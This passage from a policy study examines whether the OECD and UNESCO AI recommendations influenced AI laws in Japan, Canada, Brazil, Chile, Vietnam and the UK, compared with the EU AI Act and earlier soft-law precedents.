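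Japan's AI law contains no fines. According to White & Case's *AI Watch*, Japan has preferred soft law, although its lawmakers are now advancing a proposal for binding rules on certain harms. Japan's voluntary guidelines for business had already drawn on the OECD principles, and may have made binding duties seem less urgent. If so, a recommendation took the place of regulation for a while, even though the country passed an AI law.

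Japan would probably have passed an AI promotion act even without international recommendations. The act aimed to make the country better at developing and using AI, and the government didn't need an international organisation to persuade it to pursue that goal.

### Canada

Canada's government moved faster than Japan's or South Korea's, but its bill did not become law. It introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten privacy law. That was 36 months after the OECD Recommendation, six months after UNESCO's, and a little over a year after the European Commission proposed the AI Act.

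Canada's national AI strategy dates from 2017, so neither recommendation started its interest in AI policy. Canada was also promoting international cooperation before the OECD had a text. By December 2018, it and France had announced a plan for an International Panel on AI, which the OECD mentions. Canada, like Japan, could therefore have influenced the Recommendation.

In a companion document published in 2023, the Canadian government said it had designed the bill's approach and key definitions to align with the EU AI Act, the OECD principles and NIST's voluntary framework. This is good evidence that officials had the OECD text in mind, but it was one of three models they named, and only the EU's contained detailed legal duties. White & Case describe Canada's proposed definition of AI as similar to the EU's but more concise. A shortened definition loses the distinctive phrases that would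 show whether its drafters worked from the OECD or the EU version.

The bill would have required "high-impact" AI systems to meet safety and human-rights standards and made some reckless uses of AI a crime. A House of Commons committee took up the bill, according to the Inter-Parliamentary Union's survey *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025). It was still in committee in January 2025, when Parliament was prorogued after Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation. Unfinished government bills normally lapse when prorogation ends a session.

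The government did not reintroduce the AI bill. At a committee meeting in February 2026, members of parliament were still asking ministers and officials which direction future regulation would take. A political crisis ended the bill, but the bill was vulnerable because it had already spent 30 months in Parliament. The OECD Recommendation created no urgency, since it sets no deadline for adherents to legislate.

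Canada would probably have introduced an AI bill without the recommendations, given its own strategy, the EU's proposal and the privacy reform already under way. Counting only enacted laws would miss any influence the OECD had on the bill, because it never became law.

### Brazil

Brazil offers the clearest comparison between the OECD and the EU as models, because its legislators worked from each in turn. Members of Congress proposed the first AI bills between 2019 and 2021, according to the AI Policy Observatory's *all country summaries*. One of them, bill 21/2020, dates from February 2020, nine months after the OECD Recommendation. It used the OECD's 2019 wording to define an AI system by its human-defined objectives and its influence on real or virtual environments. Both this bill and the government's 2021 national strategy came after the OECD text and before UNESCO's.

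The Chamber of Deputies passed a version of that bill in September 2021. But in 2022 the president of the Senate, Rodrigo Pacheco, asked a commission of jurists to write a single alternative to the pending bills. The commission reported in December 2022, and Pacheco introduced its text as bill 2338/2023 in May 2023. By then the European Commission's proposal was two years old, and the AI Policy Observatory considers the new bill "heavily influenced" by it. The Senate approved the bill in December 2024.

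Under the Senate's text, developers must assess their systems' risks before release. The bill bans systems with excessive risk, such as those used for social scoring, and puts extra duties on high-risk ones in fields like hiring, credit and medical diagnosis. A public authority would enforce the rules. Much of this regulatory structure comes from the EU, but the definition of an AI system still uses the language of the OECD Recommendation, now including the 2023 revision's reference to explicit or implicit objectives.

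Some of the bill's individual rights are also close to the OECD text. Under the bill, people could learn that they are interacting with an AI system, ask for an explanation of a decision and contest it. The OECD's transparency principle covers all three, and the AI Policy Observatory contrasts these rights with the EU AI Act. However, Brazil's 2018 data protection law already lets people request a review of automated decisions, so the drafters had a domestic source for at least part of these provisions.

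The bill has been in the Chamber since the Senate vote. The Chamber created a special committee in May 2025 and began public hearings in June. The Inter-Parliamentary Union still listed the bill as being in the Chamber in May 2026. More than 40 AI bills were under discussion in the two houses. If this one passes, most of it will take effect after a delay, which the Senate's version set at one year.

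Using the EU's AI Act as a model let Brazil's drafters produce a detailed bill quickly, but opponents say the bill follows the Act too closely. They argue that the Act relies on other European laws on platforms, markets and data, which Brazil lacks, and that strict rules could hold back a country with a small AI industry.

Even without the OECD, Brazil would probably be considering an AI law, given the number of bills and the EU's example. It might already have a short law based largely on principles if not for the EU, since the Chamber had passed such a bill.

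### Chile

Chile's government introduced its AI bill in May 2024, 59 months after the OECD Recommendation and 29 months after UNESCO's. It had published its national AI policy in October 2021, after the OECD Recommendation but a month before UNESCO adopted its text. Deputies had also filed an AI bill in 2023, and Congress later combined it with the government's bill.

The Chamber of Deputies passed the bill in October 2025, according to the Inter-Parliamentary Union, and it was in the Senate in May 2026. The bill closely follows the EU's structure, sorting AI systems by risk, banning those with unacceptable risk and setting duties for high-risk ones. Its definition of an AI system follows the OECD's 2023 revision almost clause by clause, but the EU's definition is so similar that the drafters may have consulted both.

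Of the six countries, Chile is the best place to look for UNESCO's influence, because it was the first country to complete a UNESCO readiness assessment. If the assessment changed the government's 2024 bill, the bill should contain a provision that the assessors recommended, that earlier Chilean proposals lacked, and that is hard to find in the EU AI Act. Comparing the 2023 bill, the assessment and the 2024 bill would be a fair test. An official's statement that a particular clause came from the assessment would be even more convincing.

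The known order of events is consistent with the assessment having had some influence. The assessment found poor coordination between ministries on data. The science ministry later worked with the Chamber's committee on the bill, and legislators strengthened the provisions on privacy and data governance during the committee's review. An official who had worked on the assessment could easily have pressed for that change.

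But there are simpler explanations. The committee also heard from academic experts and the national AI centre, and the government proposed its own amendments. Better data governance is a common request in debates about AI, and a coordination problem between ministries is not an obvious reason to impose new duties on companies. The legislators' other main change was to redefine the risk categories, the part of the bill that most resembles European law.

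The assessment accompanied the bill and may have helped the ministry prepare for it, but this evidence is no good reason to credit it with the bill's main contents. Deputies were already proposing AI legislation in 2023, and the EU had provided a model. Chile would probably have had a similar bill without UNESCO, perhaps somewhat later.

### Vietnam

Vietnam wrote its AI law faster than any of the others. It published a national AI strategy in January 2021, after the OECD Recommendation but before UNESCO's, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *AI Regulations Come into Focus in Vietnam's Draft Law* (2025). In June 2025 the National Assembly passed a law on the digital technology industry with a chapter on AI. The government soon decided that this was not enough. In late August it told the science ministry to draft a separate law, and the ministry published a draft in late September, according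 to Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam's draft AI law* (2025). The Assembly passed the law on 10 December with 429 of 434 deputies in favour, according to Viet Nam News' *Vietnam's National Assembly passes first-ever law on artificial intelligence* (2025).

The drafting therefore took about 15 weeks, although 78 months had passed since the OECD Recommendation and 48 since UNESCO's. Most of those months passed before the government wanted such a law.

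Vietnam is not an OECD member and was not among the 46 adherents at the end of 2023. White & Case counted 49 adherents in April 2026. Two of the three new adherents are the EU and Saudi Arabia, and the third joined after June 2025. Even if the third was Vietnam, it joined after the Assembly had passed its first AI provisions, so adherence cannot explain why Vietnam began to legislate.

The government's account of its sources is vague. VJST's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the science minister, Nguyễn Mạnh Hùng, said when presenting the bill in November that it drew selectively on international legislation and experience. That account mentions neither the OECD nor UNESCO. The government also sent the Assembly a 19-page formal submission, Chính phủ's *Tờ trình dự án, dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), which is the obvious place to look for citations. An official quoted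 in Bảo's *Vietnam's Law on AI expected to be issued* (2025) said the law would place Vietnam alongside the EU, South Korea and Japan, which suggests that prestige was part of the motive.

The order of the clauses in Vietnam's definition of an AI system suggests that the OECD's 2023 definition reached Vietnam through the EU. The enacted text, in VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), includes nearly every element of the OECD's definition, including "explicit or implicit objectives". But like the EU AI Act, it puts autonomy and adaptation after deployment at the start, in the same sentence as the rest, while the OECD's definition puts them in a separate sentence at the end. Vietnam's definition also describes a system "designed" to operate with various levels of autonomy, an idea that the EU kept and the OECD dropped, though single words prove little because the text is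 a translation.

Vietnam's law seems to take a second definition, that of AI itself, from South Korea. It describes AI as the "electronic execution of human intellectual capabilities", then lists learning, reasoning, perception, judgement and language understanding. The South Korean act, then less than a year old, lists the same five abilities in the same order. Neither recommendation contains this definition.

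An earlier draft had borrowed much more from the EU. VIBonline's *Du thao Luat Tri tue nhan tao* (2025), the draft of 10 October, defined "systemic risk" as a risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models and could spread through the value chain. This is nearly a translation of the AI Act's definition. The draft also included special duties for such models, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail. Two months later, the Assembly passed a law without the definition or those duties, although its science committee had asked for provisions on the risks of foundation models.

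The bill presented in November capped fines at 2 billion dong (about $76,000) for organisations, or 2% of the previous year's revenue for serious violations, according to Vietnam Law Magazine's *Lawmakers discuss governance framework tailored to AI sector*. The enacted law instead leaves administrative penalties to the government. A decree on which authorities supervise AI took effect in May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Decree implementing Law on Artificial Intelligence including AI authority governance* (2026).

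The law does require companies to tell users when they are dealing with an AI system and to label realistic synthetic images, audio and video. Companies must also classify their systems by risk and notify the ministry of medium- and high-risk ones. High-risk systems need a conformity assessment before use. If a high-risk system causes harm even though everyone followed the rules, its deployer must usually pay compensation. Systems in use before March 2026 have until March 2027 to comply, or September 2027 in health, education and finance.

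UNESCO published its readiness report on Vietnam in October 2025, when the draft AI law was already public. In an account of the report, Truong (2025) writes that two other laws from that year had turned many of UNESCO's principles, such as transparency and respect for human rights, into legislation. Those laws also came before the report, and they share only broad themes with the principles. Vietnam's assessment is even less likely than Chile's to have determined the contents of an AI law.

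Vietnam would almost certainly have legislated without either recommendation. The government presented the law as a way to carry out Party resolutions on technology, compete for investment and control risks. The Party held nearly every vote and could pass the law whenever it chose.

### The EU AI Act as a rival model

The EU AI Act may explain more of these laws' contents than the two recommendations do. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the spread of EU rules beyond Europe the "Brussels effect". She argues that a firm selling in the EU must follow EU rules there, and may find it cheaper to follow them everywhere than to make two versions of a product. Once it has paid to comply, it has a reason to want the same rules at home, so that local competitors bear the same costs. Governments may then copy EU law, partly under pressure from those companies and partly because they can use an existing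 text that looks tested.

Vietnam's law is a "clear manifestation of the Brussels effect", according to IAPP's *Vietnam's first standalone AI law*. Its risk classes, conformity assessments and separate roles for provider and deployer support that view. Brazil's and Chile's bills have similar structures, and Canada's government named the EU act as a model. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a study of five early sets of AI rules, also groups Canada and Brazil with the EU, finding that all three cover both particular uses of AI and the technology itself, whereas China and the United States concentrated on the technology.

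Brazil provides the best evidence that the EU's model displaced the OECD's. Its first bill used OECD wording and relied mainly on principles. After the European Commission published its AI Act proposal, Brazilian jurists wrote a bill with risk categories and a regulator. Brazil adhered to the OECD Recommendation throughout, so adherence cannot explain the change. Other things changed in those years, including public opinion about AI, but the jurists reported just after ChatGPT's release, too soon for it to have inspired their main design.

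The evidence that market pressure caused the copying is weaker. Vietnam's science committee hoped that the law would promote mutual recognition of technology and improve the country's place in global value chains, and the law encourages recognition of conformity assessments. A country that exports to Europe has good reason to want such recognition. However, a Vietnamese company that sells AI in the EU must comply with the AI Act whatever Vietnam's own law requires, and it avoids a second assessment only if the EU agrees to recognise the one done in Vietnam. To establish Bradford's mechanism, a researcher would need to find exporters asking for EU-style rules, or show that countries with more trade at stake copied more.

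Timing also suggests that imitation mattered. Canada introduced its bill and Brazil's jurists finished theirs before the AI Act became law, so neither could have learned from its results. They may have copied it because the EU had prestige as a regulator, or because no other government had published anything so complete.

Japan is the clearest exception to the Brussels effect. It is a rich country with large exporters, yet almost a year after the EU finished the AI Act, its parliament passed a law to promote AI that contains no fines. South Korea adopted some ideas similar to the EU's but combined them with industrial policy, and its first bill came nine months before the Commission's proposal. Vietnam published a draft with some of the EU's most demanding provisions, then removed them within weeks. Canada's bill failed despite its alignment with the EU. Countries seem to adopt the outline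 of a large market's rules more readily than the costly parts.

White & Case note that the EU amended its AI Act in 2026, so countries that copied the 2024 version may now have rules that differ from the EU's. This weakens the case for copying the Act to achieve common standards, unless legislatures are willing to keep amending their laws to match.

The OECD and EU definitions are so closely related that a country copying one also imports much of the other. For enforceable duties, the AI Act is far more useful, especially to a ministry that has 15 weeks to write a law. It specifies who must do what, and when, while the OECD gives a drafter one broad category of "AI actors" and a principle that they should manage risk.

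The table shows the number of complete months from each recommendation to enactment. For countries without a law, it shows the minimum as of late May 2026. It lists a text as an influence on a law only if distinctive wording, a recognisable legal structure or a statement from the drafters supports the link, not if the two merely share a theme.

| Country | Outcome | Months from OECD text | Months from UNESCO text | Demonstrated influence of the recommendations | Demonstrated influence of the EU AI Act |
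|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Law, December 2024 | 67 | 37 | OECD wording in one definition | Possible, but hard to separate from domestic aims |
| Japan | Law, May 2025 | 72 | 42 | None specific; a general reference to international norms | None |
| Vietnam | Law, December 2025 | 78 | 48 | OECD definition, probably through the EU | Risk classes and conformity assessment; more in the draft |
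| Brazil | Bill passed by the Senate | At least 84 | At least 54 | OECD definitions in the 2020 bill and the Senate's text | Risk categories |
| Chile | Bill passed by the Chamber | At least 84 | At least 54 | OECD definition; only timing links UNESCO's assessment to the bill | Risk categories |
| Canada | Bill lapsed, January 2025 | At least 84 | At least 54 | Government named the OECD principles as a model | Government named the act as a model |

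## What parliamentary records show

Parliamentary debates, questions and committee reports can show whether legislators knew about the OECD and UNESCO recommendations and how they used them. There appears to be no reliable count of mentions of the recommendations in any legislature. Published counts cover mentions of AI in general, and the evidence about the recommendations consists of scattered examples. The fullest example is a debate in the UK House of Commons in May 2023.

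### What a mention can reveal

A legislator who mentions a recommendation has at least heard of it, but the mention connects it directly to a law only when it identifies the recommendation as the source of a clause. A Peruvian committee did this when it took its definition of AI from the OECD just before the final vote. Legislators also cite recommendations to argue about policy. An opposition member can demand action by asking what the government has done about a text it endorsed, and a minister can cite the same text to argue that existing policy already meets it.

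A mention of a recommendation in parliamentary debate doesn't prove that the speaker has read it or that it changed anyone's mind. Politicians often cite an authority for a position they already hold. The absence of a mention is also hard to interpret. The US Congress put much of the OECD's definition of AI into its AI act of 2020, and drafters can copy such a definition without anyone naming the OECD in debate.

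### Counts of AI in legislatures

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* contains the broadest count, covering the legislative records of 73 countries, Hong Kong and Macao. The phrase "artificial intelligence" appeared in 1,557 sessions in 2023 and 1,889 in 2024, a rise of 21.3%. The 2024 figure was more than nine times the 2016 figure. Each session counts as one mention, so a whole day of speeches about AI counts the same as one passing remark.

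These figures measure interest in AI, not in the recommendations. They don't show in how many of the 1,889 sessions, if any, members discussed the OECD.

The totals also depend heavily on a few countries. Spain had 314 mentions in 2024, a sixth of the total, followed by Ireland with 145 and Australia with 123. Eighteen of the 75 places had none. Spain's lead may partly reflect how its parliament divides and publishes its proceedings. Stanford HAI found that countries with more parliamentary discussion of AI have generally passed more AI laws, although Belgium, Portugal and Russia are exceptions. This is weak evidence that discussion leads to legislation, because every bill generates debate. The United Kingdom had the second-highest total for 2016 to 2024, with 710 mentions, but in September 2026 a parliamentary committee was still asking for a dedicated AI bill.

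There is no comparable figure for 2025. The policymaking section of Stanford HAI's 2026 edition instead counts witnesses at US congressional hearings on AI. The number rose from five in 2017 to 18 in 2022, jumped to 131 in 2023 and was 102 in 2025. Congressional interest in AI therefore rose much more in the year after ChatGPT's release than in the three years after the OECD adopted its Recommendation. Mentions of AI in US committee reports also rose, from about 74 in 2021–22 to 136 in 2023–24.

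### Searching for the recommendations by name

Mentions of the recommendations are harder to count than mentions of AI, because speakers rarely use the recommendations' official titles. The Commons debate of May 2023 had UNESCO in its title and was about UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, but members referred to the "UNESCO AI ethics framework" and the minister to a "recommendation on the ethics of AI". A search for the official title would have missed every speech.

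Shorter search terms have the opposite problem of returning irrelevant results. Legislators often cite the OECD on tax, schools and growth, and even in discussions of AI they may mean a different OECD text. When the UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for evidence on AI, the Global Network Initiative, a group that includes technology companies and human rights organisations, referred it to the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. *GNI Submission to the UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* lists those guidelines alongside human rights treaties. They are separate from the OECD's AI recommendation and much older.

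A comparison with the EU AI Act would have similar problems. In the same Commons debate, one member praised the European Union's "risk-based approach" without naming the Act, which was still a proposal. The comparison would mean little in the European Parliament, whose members spent years writing the Act and would have named it often. A fair comparison in the US Congress, and in Latin American, African and Asian legislatures, would need search terms in the local language and someone to read the results.

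Reading a random sample would be more reliable than a keyword search. Suppose researchers read 200 of the 1,889 sessions from 2024 and found that members mentioned either recommendation in ten of them. The best estimate of the share of all 2024 sessions with a mention would be 5%, with a 95% margin of error of about three percentage points. If they found no mentions, they could be fairly confident that the true share was below 1.5%. Doing the same for 2018, 2020 and 2022 would show whether mentions grew after each recommendation or only after ChatGPT.

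### The Commons debate of May 2023

Darren Jones, then an opposition Labour member, secured a debate on the UK's national AI strategy and UNESCO's framework for 22 May 2023. This was a day short of 18 months after UNESCO adopted its Recommendation and four years after the OECD adopted its own. It was an adjournment debate, a short exchange at the end of the day in which a member raises a subject and a minister replies, but the House takes no decision on the subject.

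Jones told the House that he had worked with UNESCO on the framework for several years and was a parliamentary lead in the OECD's network of legislators on AI, according to Hansard (2023), the official record. He asked the minister to explain how the government was carrying out its commitments from "the 2021 signing", but no government had signed anything. He also credited the adoption to the members of the United Nations, although the United States was outside UNESCO at the time. Despite his unusually close links with both organisations, Jones made the text sound more like a treaty than it was.

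Jim Shannon of the Democratic Unionist Party, the only other member to speak before the minister, intervened to ask whether ministers should talk to UNESCO about assessing the AI used in British industry. Shannon had heard of UNESCO's work, but he didn't ask about anything specific in the Recommendation.

Jones then argued that the UNESCO framework was not enough, and asked for closer cooperation with other governments on testing the most advanced AI, mainly those of Canada, the United States and, as far as possible, China. Jones also wanted a faster way for Parliament to make law, and thought it a mistake to rely on guidance from existing regulators, many of which lacked the necessary expertise. Jones cited the EU to support the case for legislation, but not the passage in which UNESCO tells governments to take whatever legislative measures may be required.

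The minister, Paul Scully, replied that the UK had helped to develop the Recommendation and had shown its commitment to responsible AI by adopting it. He said existing policy "aligns with the values of UNESCO's recommendation", according to Parallel Parliament's *National AI Strategy and UNESCO AI Ethics Framework* (2023). As evidence, he said the UK was negotiating the Council of Europe's AI treaty, which would protect human rights. It was also paying for courses and scholarships to bring a wider range of people into AI work, and funding a data project to help AI reduce carbon emissions.

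None of the three was a law, and Scully did not say that the Recommendation had led to any of them. The answer has the same weakness as the OECD's monitoring reports, since almost any government with an AI budget could have given a similar one.

Scully urged Jones to "exercise caution" before concluding that the government saw no need for legislation, but he did not promise a bill. For the time being, the government was building on existing regulation. A policy paper from March 2023 had set out five principles for regulators, and the government wanted to test possible rules with scientists and companies.

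The OECD may have influenced this policy more than it appears from the debate. Its 2024 review listed the UK's cross-sectoral principles among the policies that refer to or draw on its Recommendation. Scully presented the five principles as a British innovation and mentioned the OECD's only in passing, when describing the UK's work abroad. If the OECD's account is right, the minister was defending a policy partly based on one nonbinding text while answering a question about another. Soft law would also have helped the government postpone binding rules.

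### From the debate to the committee report of 2026

The May debate did not lead to a law. Five weeks later, on 29 June 2023, the Conservative member Matt Warman opened what appears to have been the Commons' first general debate on AI and called it "extraordinary" that there had not been one before (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Both debates took place within eight months of ChatGPT's release, and Scully had mentioned ChatGPT as a reason to move quickly. Part of the May debate's title came from UNESCO's text, but ChatGPT is probably a much better explanation for why Parliament was discussing AI that spring.

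Later accounts can exaggerate what a debate achieved. *Parliamentary Debate on AI Regulation & UNESCO’s AI Ethics*, published by IFET, a forum of legislators that Jones founded, reports that Jones called for the UK to host a global summit on AI safety. The UK hosted one that November, but the speech in Hansard contains no such call. Jones asked ministers to play "more of a convening role" on testing advanced AI, and hoped that a new international organisation proposed by OpenAI might be based in Britain.

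Ministers' statements in debate can also become outdated. Scully had told the House about £900 million for a supercomputer and a national computing resource for AI research. In August 2024, according to Stanford HAI, a new Labour government withdrew £1.3 billion promised for projects of this kind, saying its predecessor had not properly funded them.

In March 2025, Baroness Griffin of Princethorpe, a member of the House of Lords, asked what plans the government had "to develop and implement" an ethical framework for AI, as if the UK did not have one. A minister answered in April (UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025)). The question did not mention UNESCO, whose framework the UK had endorsed more than three years earlier.

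The Joint Committee on Human Rights began an inquiry into AI in July 2025. It held ten hearings, received more than 70 written submissions and published its conclusions on 14 September 2026, 57 months after UNESCO adopted its AI recommendation. The committee's report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), calls on the government to introduce an AI bill and create a new regulator. The examples that worried the committee were mostly domestic: sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, profiling of prisoners, software that flags workers for discipline without good reason, and facial recognition in public places.

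A UK parliamentary committee found that existing law mostly applies once someone uses an AI system, which puts the burden on users instead of the companies that designed it. Regulators cannot test systems before release or stop a dangerous one from reaching the market. The government's AI Security Institute tests models, but developers cooperate voluntarily. *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (UK Parliament, 2026) reports that the committee wants the law to ban some uses, require prior approval for others, and make everyone in the supply chain check for risks to human rights. Its 20 recommendations include a ban on inferring people's emotions (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*). The government's reply was due in mid-November.

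The committee's proposals are much closer to the EU AI Act than to either recommendation. Like the Act, they would sort systems by risk, prohibit some uses and put heavier duties on riskier systems. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, nevertheless said that no country yet had an adequate approach to AI, a criticism that presumably applies to the EU's approach too.

The table of contents of the Joint Committee on Human Rights report has a heading for the Council of Europe's AI treaty but none for the OECD or UNESCO recommendation, although the chapters may still cite them. The committee's summary and press notice do not mention either recommendation. At one hearing, members planned to ask legal experts about principles that the UK had signed up to, apparently the Council of Europe's (UK Parliament). A human rights committee would naturally prefer a human rights treaty, so this is weak evidence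 about what other committees use. But the inquiry was probably the best opportunity since 2023 for UNESCO's text to influence British legislation, and the inquiry's main conclusions do not appear to depend on that text.

### The Inter-Parliamentary Union's tracker

Since February 2025, the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), an organisation of national parliaments, has tracked legislatures' bills, inquiries, resolutions, hearings and working groups on AI. Parliaments supply the information, and the IPU updates its tracker monthly. By 25 May 2026, the tracker covered 68 countries.

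The table shows how often selected texts and one concern appear in the first 50 country entries, which run alphabetically from Algeria to the Republic of Korea. Seventeen of the 50 countries are in the EU.

| Named in the entry | Entries (of 50) | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| OECD Recommendation | 0 | None |
| UNESCO Recommendation | 1 | Ecuador |
| Council of Europe AI treaty | 1 | Portugal |
| EU AI Act, as a model or parallel outside the EU | 3 | Brazil, Morocco, Peru |
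| Deepfakes | 20 | Argentina, India, Norway and 17 others |

The zero for the OECD is misleading because the OECD's wording appears in Peru's law, South Korea's act and Brazil's bill. The Inter-Parliamentary Union has entries for all three countries, but its short summaries describe what a bill does and rarely explain where its wording came from. A researcher who relied on them would miss some of the clearest known cases of influence.

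The deepfake figure is more informative. Legislators in at least 20 countries took up a problem that voters could see, and many of their bills would amend criminal law instead of creating a general framework for AI. A recommendation of broad principles gives little help in drafting a criminal offence.

Ecuador's entry shows one way UNESCO's Recommendation reaches a parliament. In September 2025, officials and a UNESCO representative discussed a pending AI bill, and participants cited the Recommendation in arguing that AI must remain subject to democratic principles. The citation is unsurprising, since a UNESCO representative took part. The discussion cannot explain why Ecuador began considering a law, because its committee had been holding hearings on the bill since at least November 2024. It could still have affected the bill's text, and comparing versions from before and after September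 2025 would show whether it did.

### Texts addressed to parliaments

The IPU has also produced its own soft law, addressed to legislators instead of governments. In October 2024 it adopted a resolution on AI and democracy. According to the Parliament of Kenya's *Report of the Proceedings of the Artificial Intelligence Conference*, speakers of parliaments cited the resolution a year later at a conference in Kuala Lumpur, when they called for clear, strong laws and more involvement in international talks on AI.

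The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) organised the conference with the IPU and the Commonwealth Parliamentary Association (CPA). It took place in late November 2025 and drew more than 200 legislators and experts from about 70 countries, according to UNDP's *Parliaments at the heart of governing responsible AI* (2026). The resulting declaration contains 13 recommendations, according to the CPA. It urges parliaments to set common rules, especially against misinformation and AI-generated imitations in politics, and to review their data protection, privacy and cybersecurity laws (IPU, 2025). These recommendations are closer to a legislator's work than most of the OECD's recommendations to governments, but they are also nonbinding.

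Kenya's Senate began debating an AI bill in February 2026, less than three months after the conference, but the demand for regulation predated the declaration. In June 2025, Kenya's other chamber, the National Assembly, passed a motion that called for AI regulation and cited misinformation, privacy and discrimination. The conference might have helped senators prepare for the bill.

UNDP followed with a guidance note on 7 October 2026, *Parliaments and Artificial Intelligence*, which covers parliaments' main concerns about AI, how they have begun to act and what support they need. *Harnessing AI for Human Development requires future-proofed parliaments* describes UNDP's offer, made before the Kuala Lumpur conference, to help parliaments track AI's effects and risks, train members and committees to specialise, and hold public hearings. Like UNESCO with its readiness assessments, UNDP offers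 to meet the need it describes, so its account of demand deserves some caution. But a shortage of expertise is plausible, and it would limit what legislators can do with a recommendation even after they have read it.

### Whether recommendations stop at the ministry

Legislators may seldom mention recommendations because these go to ministries and seldom reach parliament. UNESCO's members had to submit its Recommendation to their national authorities by November 2022, though not necessarily to parliament. In the Commons debate six months after the deadline, neither Jones nor Scully mentioned a submission. Jones had followed the text closely and would probably have mentioned one.

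Government officials fell from 35% of witnesses at US congressional AI hearings in 2017–18 to 10% in 2025, while industry's share rose from 13% to 37%, according to Stanford HAI. But there were so many more witnesses in 2025 that 10% was still about ten officials, twice the total number of witnesses in 2017. Officials are the people most likely to have worked on an OECD text, so Congress had more chances to hear about one from them in 2025 than in 2017.

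The explanation does not fit the case of the OECD's definition well. Legislators in Brazil and the United States introduced bills containing the definition within ten months of its adoption in 2019, so they evidently found the text easily once they needed one.

It fits UNESCO's Recommendation somewhat better. In the UK, a member who had worked with UNESCO raised the Recommendation, and in Ecuador a UNESCO representative took part in the discussion. These two examples could be chance, but they suggest that the Recommendation reaches parliaments mainly through personal contact. UNESCO has since published a brief on AI law for legislators. If lack of access was the main obstacle, citations should become more common in parliaments that receive such material, including among members with no connection to UNESCO.

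The recommendations seem to have led to no new duties more because legislators found them of little use than because they didn't know about them. Jones knew UNESCO's text well and had good reason to use it against the government, but cited the EU when arguing for legislation. The human rights committee had 14 months and a specialist adviser, and proposed a law structured much like the EU's. Sending parliaments more copies of the recommendations would not change this, because a legislator who wants to regulate companies would still have to decide which ones to regulate, what they must do and who will enforce it.

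## How fast earlier nonbinding standards became law

The AI recommendations are too recent to show how many countries legislate within ten or twenty years of a nonbinding text's publication. Five older texts give some idea, although their subjects differ widely and some have much better records than others.

- The OECD adopted its privacy Guidelines in September 1980. Under them, organisations should use personal data only for the purposes they stated, keep it secure, and let people see and correct data about themselves, according to a summary by ISW Legal.
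- The World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a code on marketing breast-milk substitutes in 1981. In the 1970s critics had accused Nestlé of discouraging mothers from breastfeeding, particularly in developing countries, as the Taipei Times (2022) recounts. Under the code, formula companies should not give health workers gifts or pay them commission on sales.
- The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a small group that the G7 governments set up in 1989, issued 40 recommendations on money laundering in 1990. Countries should make money laundering a crime, and require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious payments. The FATF added standards on terrorist financing in 2001.
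- The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted its Model Law on Electronic Commerce in June 1996. The laws of many countries still required paper originals or did not recognise digital signatures, as the United Nations (1996) explained at the time. The Model Law is a draft statute that removes such obstacles.
- The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in June 2011. Governments should protect people from abuses by companies, and companies should look for harm in their own operations and supply chains and deal with it.

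### Counts after five, ten and twenty years

| Text | What the count covers | Before the text | About 5 years later | About 10 years later | About 20 years later | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD privacy Guidelines (1980) | Jurisdictions with a privacy law | 9 | 13 | 22 | 44 | 172 |
| WHO code (1981) | Countries with any related legal measure | No count | No count | No count | No count (103 after 30 years) | 146 |
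| FATF standards on terrorist financing (2001) | Countries with a law against it (only strong laws after 2001) | Fewer than 10 | No count | About 20 (after 8 years) | Over 100 (after 14 years) | Nearly all |
| UNCITRAL Model Law (1996) | States with a law based on it or influenced by it | 0 | 18–27 | 35–44 | 65–70 | 88 |
| UN Guiding Principles (2011) | Countries requiring human rights checks by companies | No count | No count | No count | Not yet due | No count |

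The figures up to 2000 come from Greenleaf's *Global Tables of Data Privacy Laws and Bills* (2015), which lists the year of each jurisdiction's first privacy law. These figures include a few territories, such as Greenland and Jersey. The latest figure, for March 2025, comes from Greenleaf's *172 Countries with Data Privacy Laws* (2025). Other methods give slightly different totals. For example, IAPP's *Notes on the updated global privacy law and DPA directory* counts 179 of 240 jurisdictions.

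The Model Law figures are ranges because nine states later replaced an earlier law based on the Model Law, and UNCITRAL's list gives only the newer date. The lower figures leave those states out until that date, and the higher ones assume that all nine acted early. UNCITRAL also uses a broad count, which includes the United Kingdom among the 88 states only because territories such as Bermuda and Jersey have adopted the text.

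The FATF figures come from a talk by the political scientist Julia Morse, which the UCLA Burkle Center published. They cover terrorist financing because Morse gives no yearly count of money-laundering laws. She says only that very few countries had any in the 1990s.

There seems to be no comparable worldwide count of countries that have put the 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights into law, but even a generous count for the first ten years would be small. France passed a law in 2017 that requires large companies to look for human rights abuses in their supply chains, and Germany and Norway passed similar laws in 2021. The EU adopted a similar directive in 2024, then postponed it in 2025 after companies complained about the burden.

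### Laws that came before the text

Eight of the OECD's 24 members already had a privacy law when it adopted its Guidelines (the ninth early law in the table is Greenland's). Those members had reason to want common rules that resembled their own, so reverse influence, from law to standard, is at least as likely here as it is for the OECD's AI definition. The number of members with a law rose to 10 by 1985, 15 by 1990 and 22 by 2000. Japan followed in 2003, and Turkey still had only a bill in 2015.

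Most of the rise during the 1980s could be due to either the Guidelines or a binding treaty on data protection, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in January 1981, four months after the OECD adopted the Guidelines. Five of the seven OECD members that passed their first privacy law between 1981 and 1990 were European. Only the other two, Canada and Australia, clearly had no such treaty to prepare for.

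Australia's case is unusually clear because the preamble to its Privacy Act of 1988 states that the OECD had recommended that members take the Guidelines into account in their legislation. The Act came more than eight years after the Guidelines.

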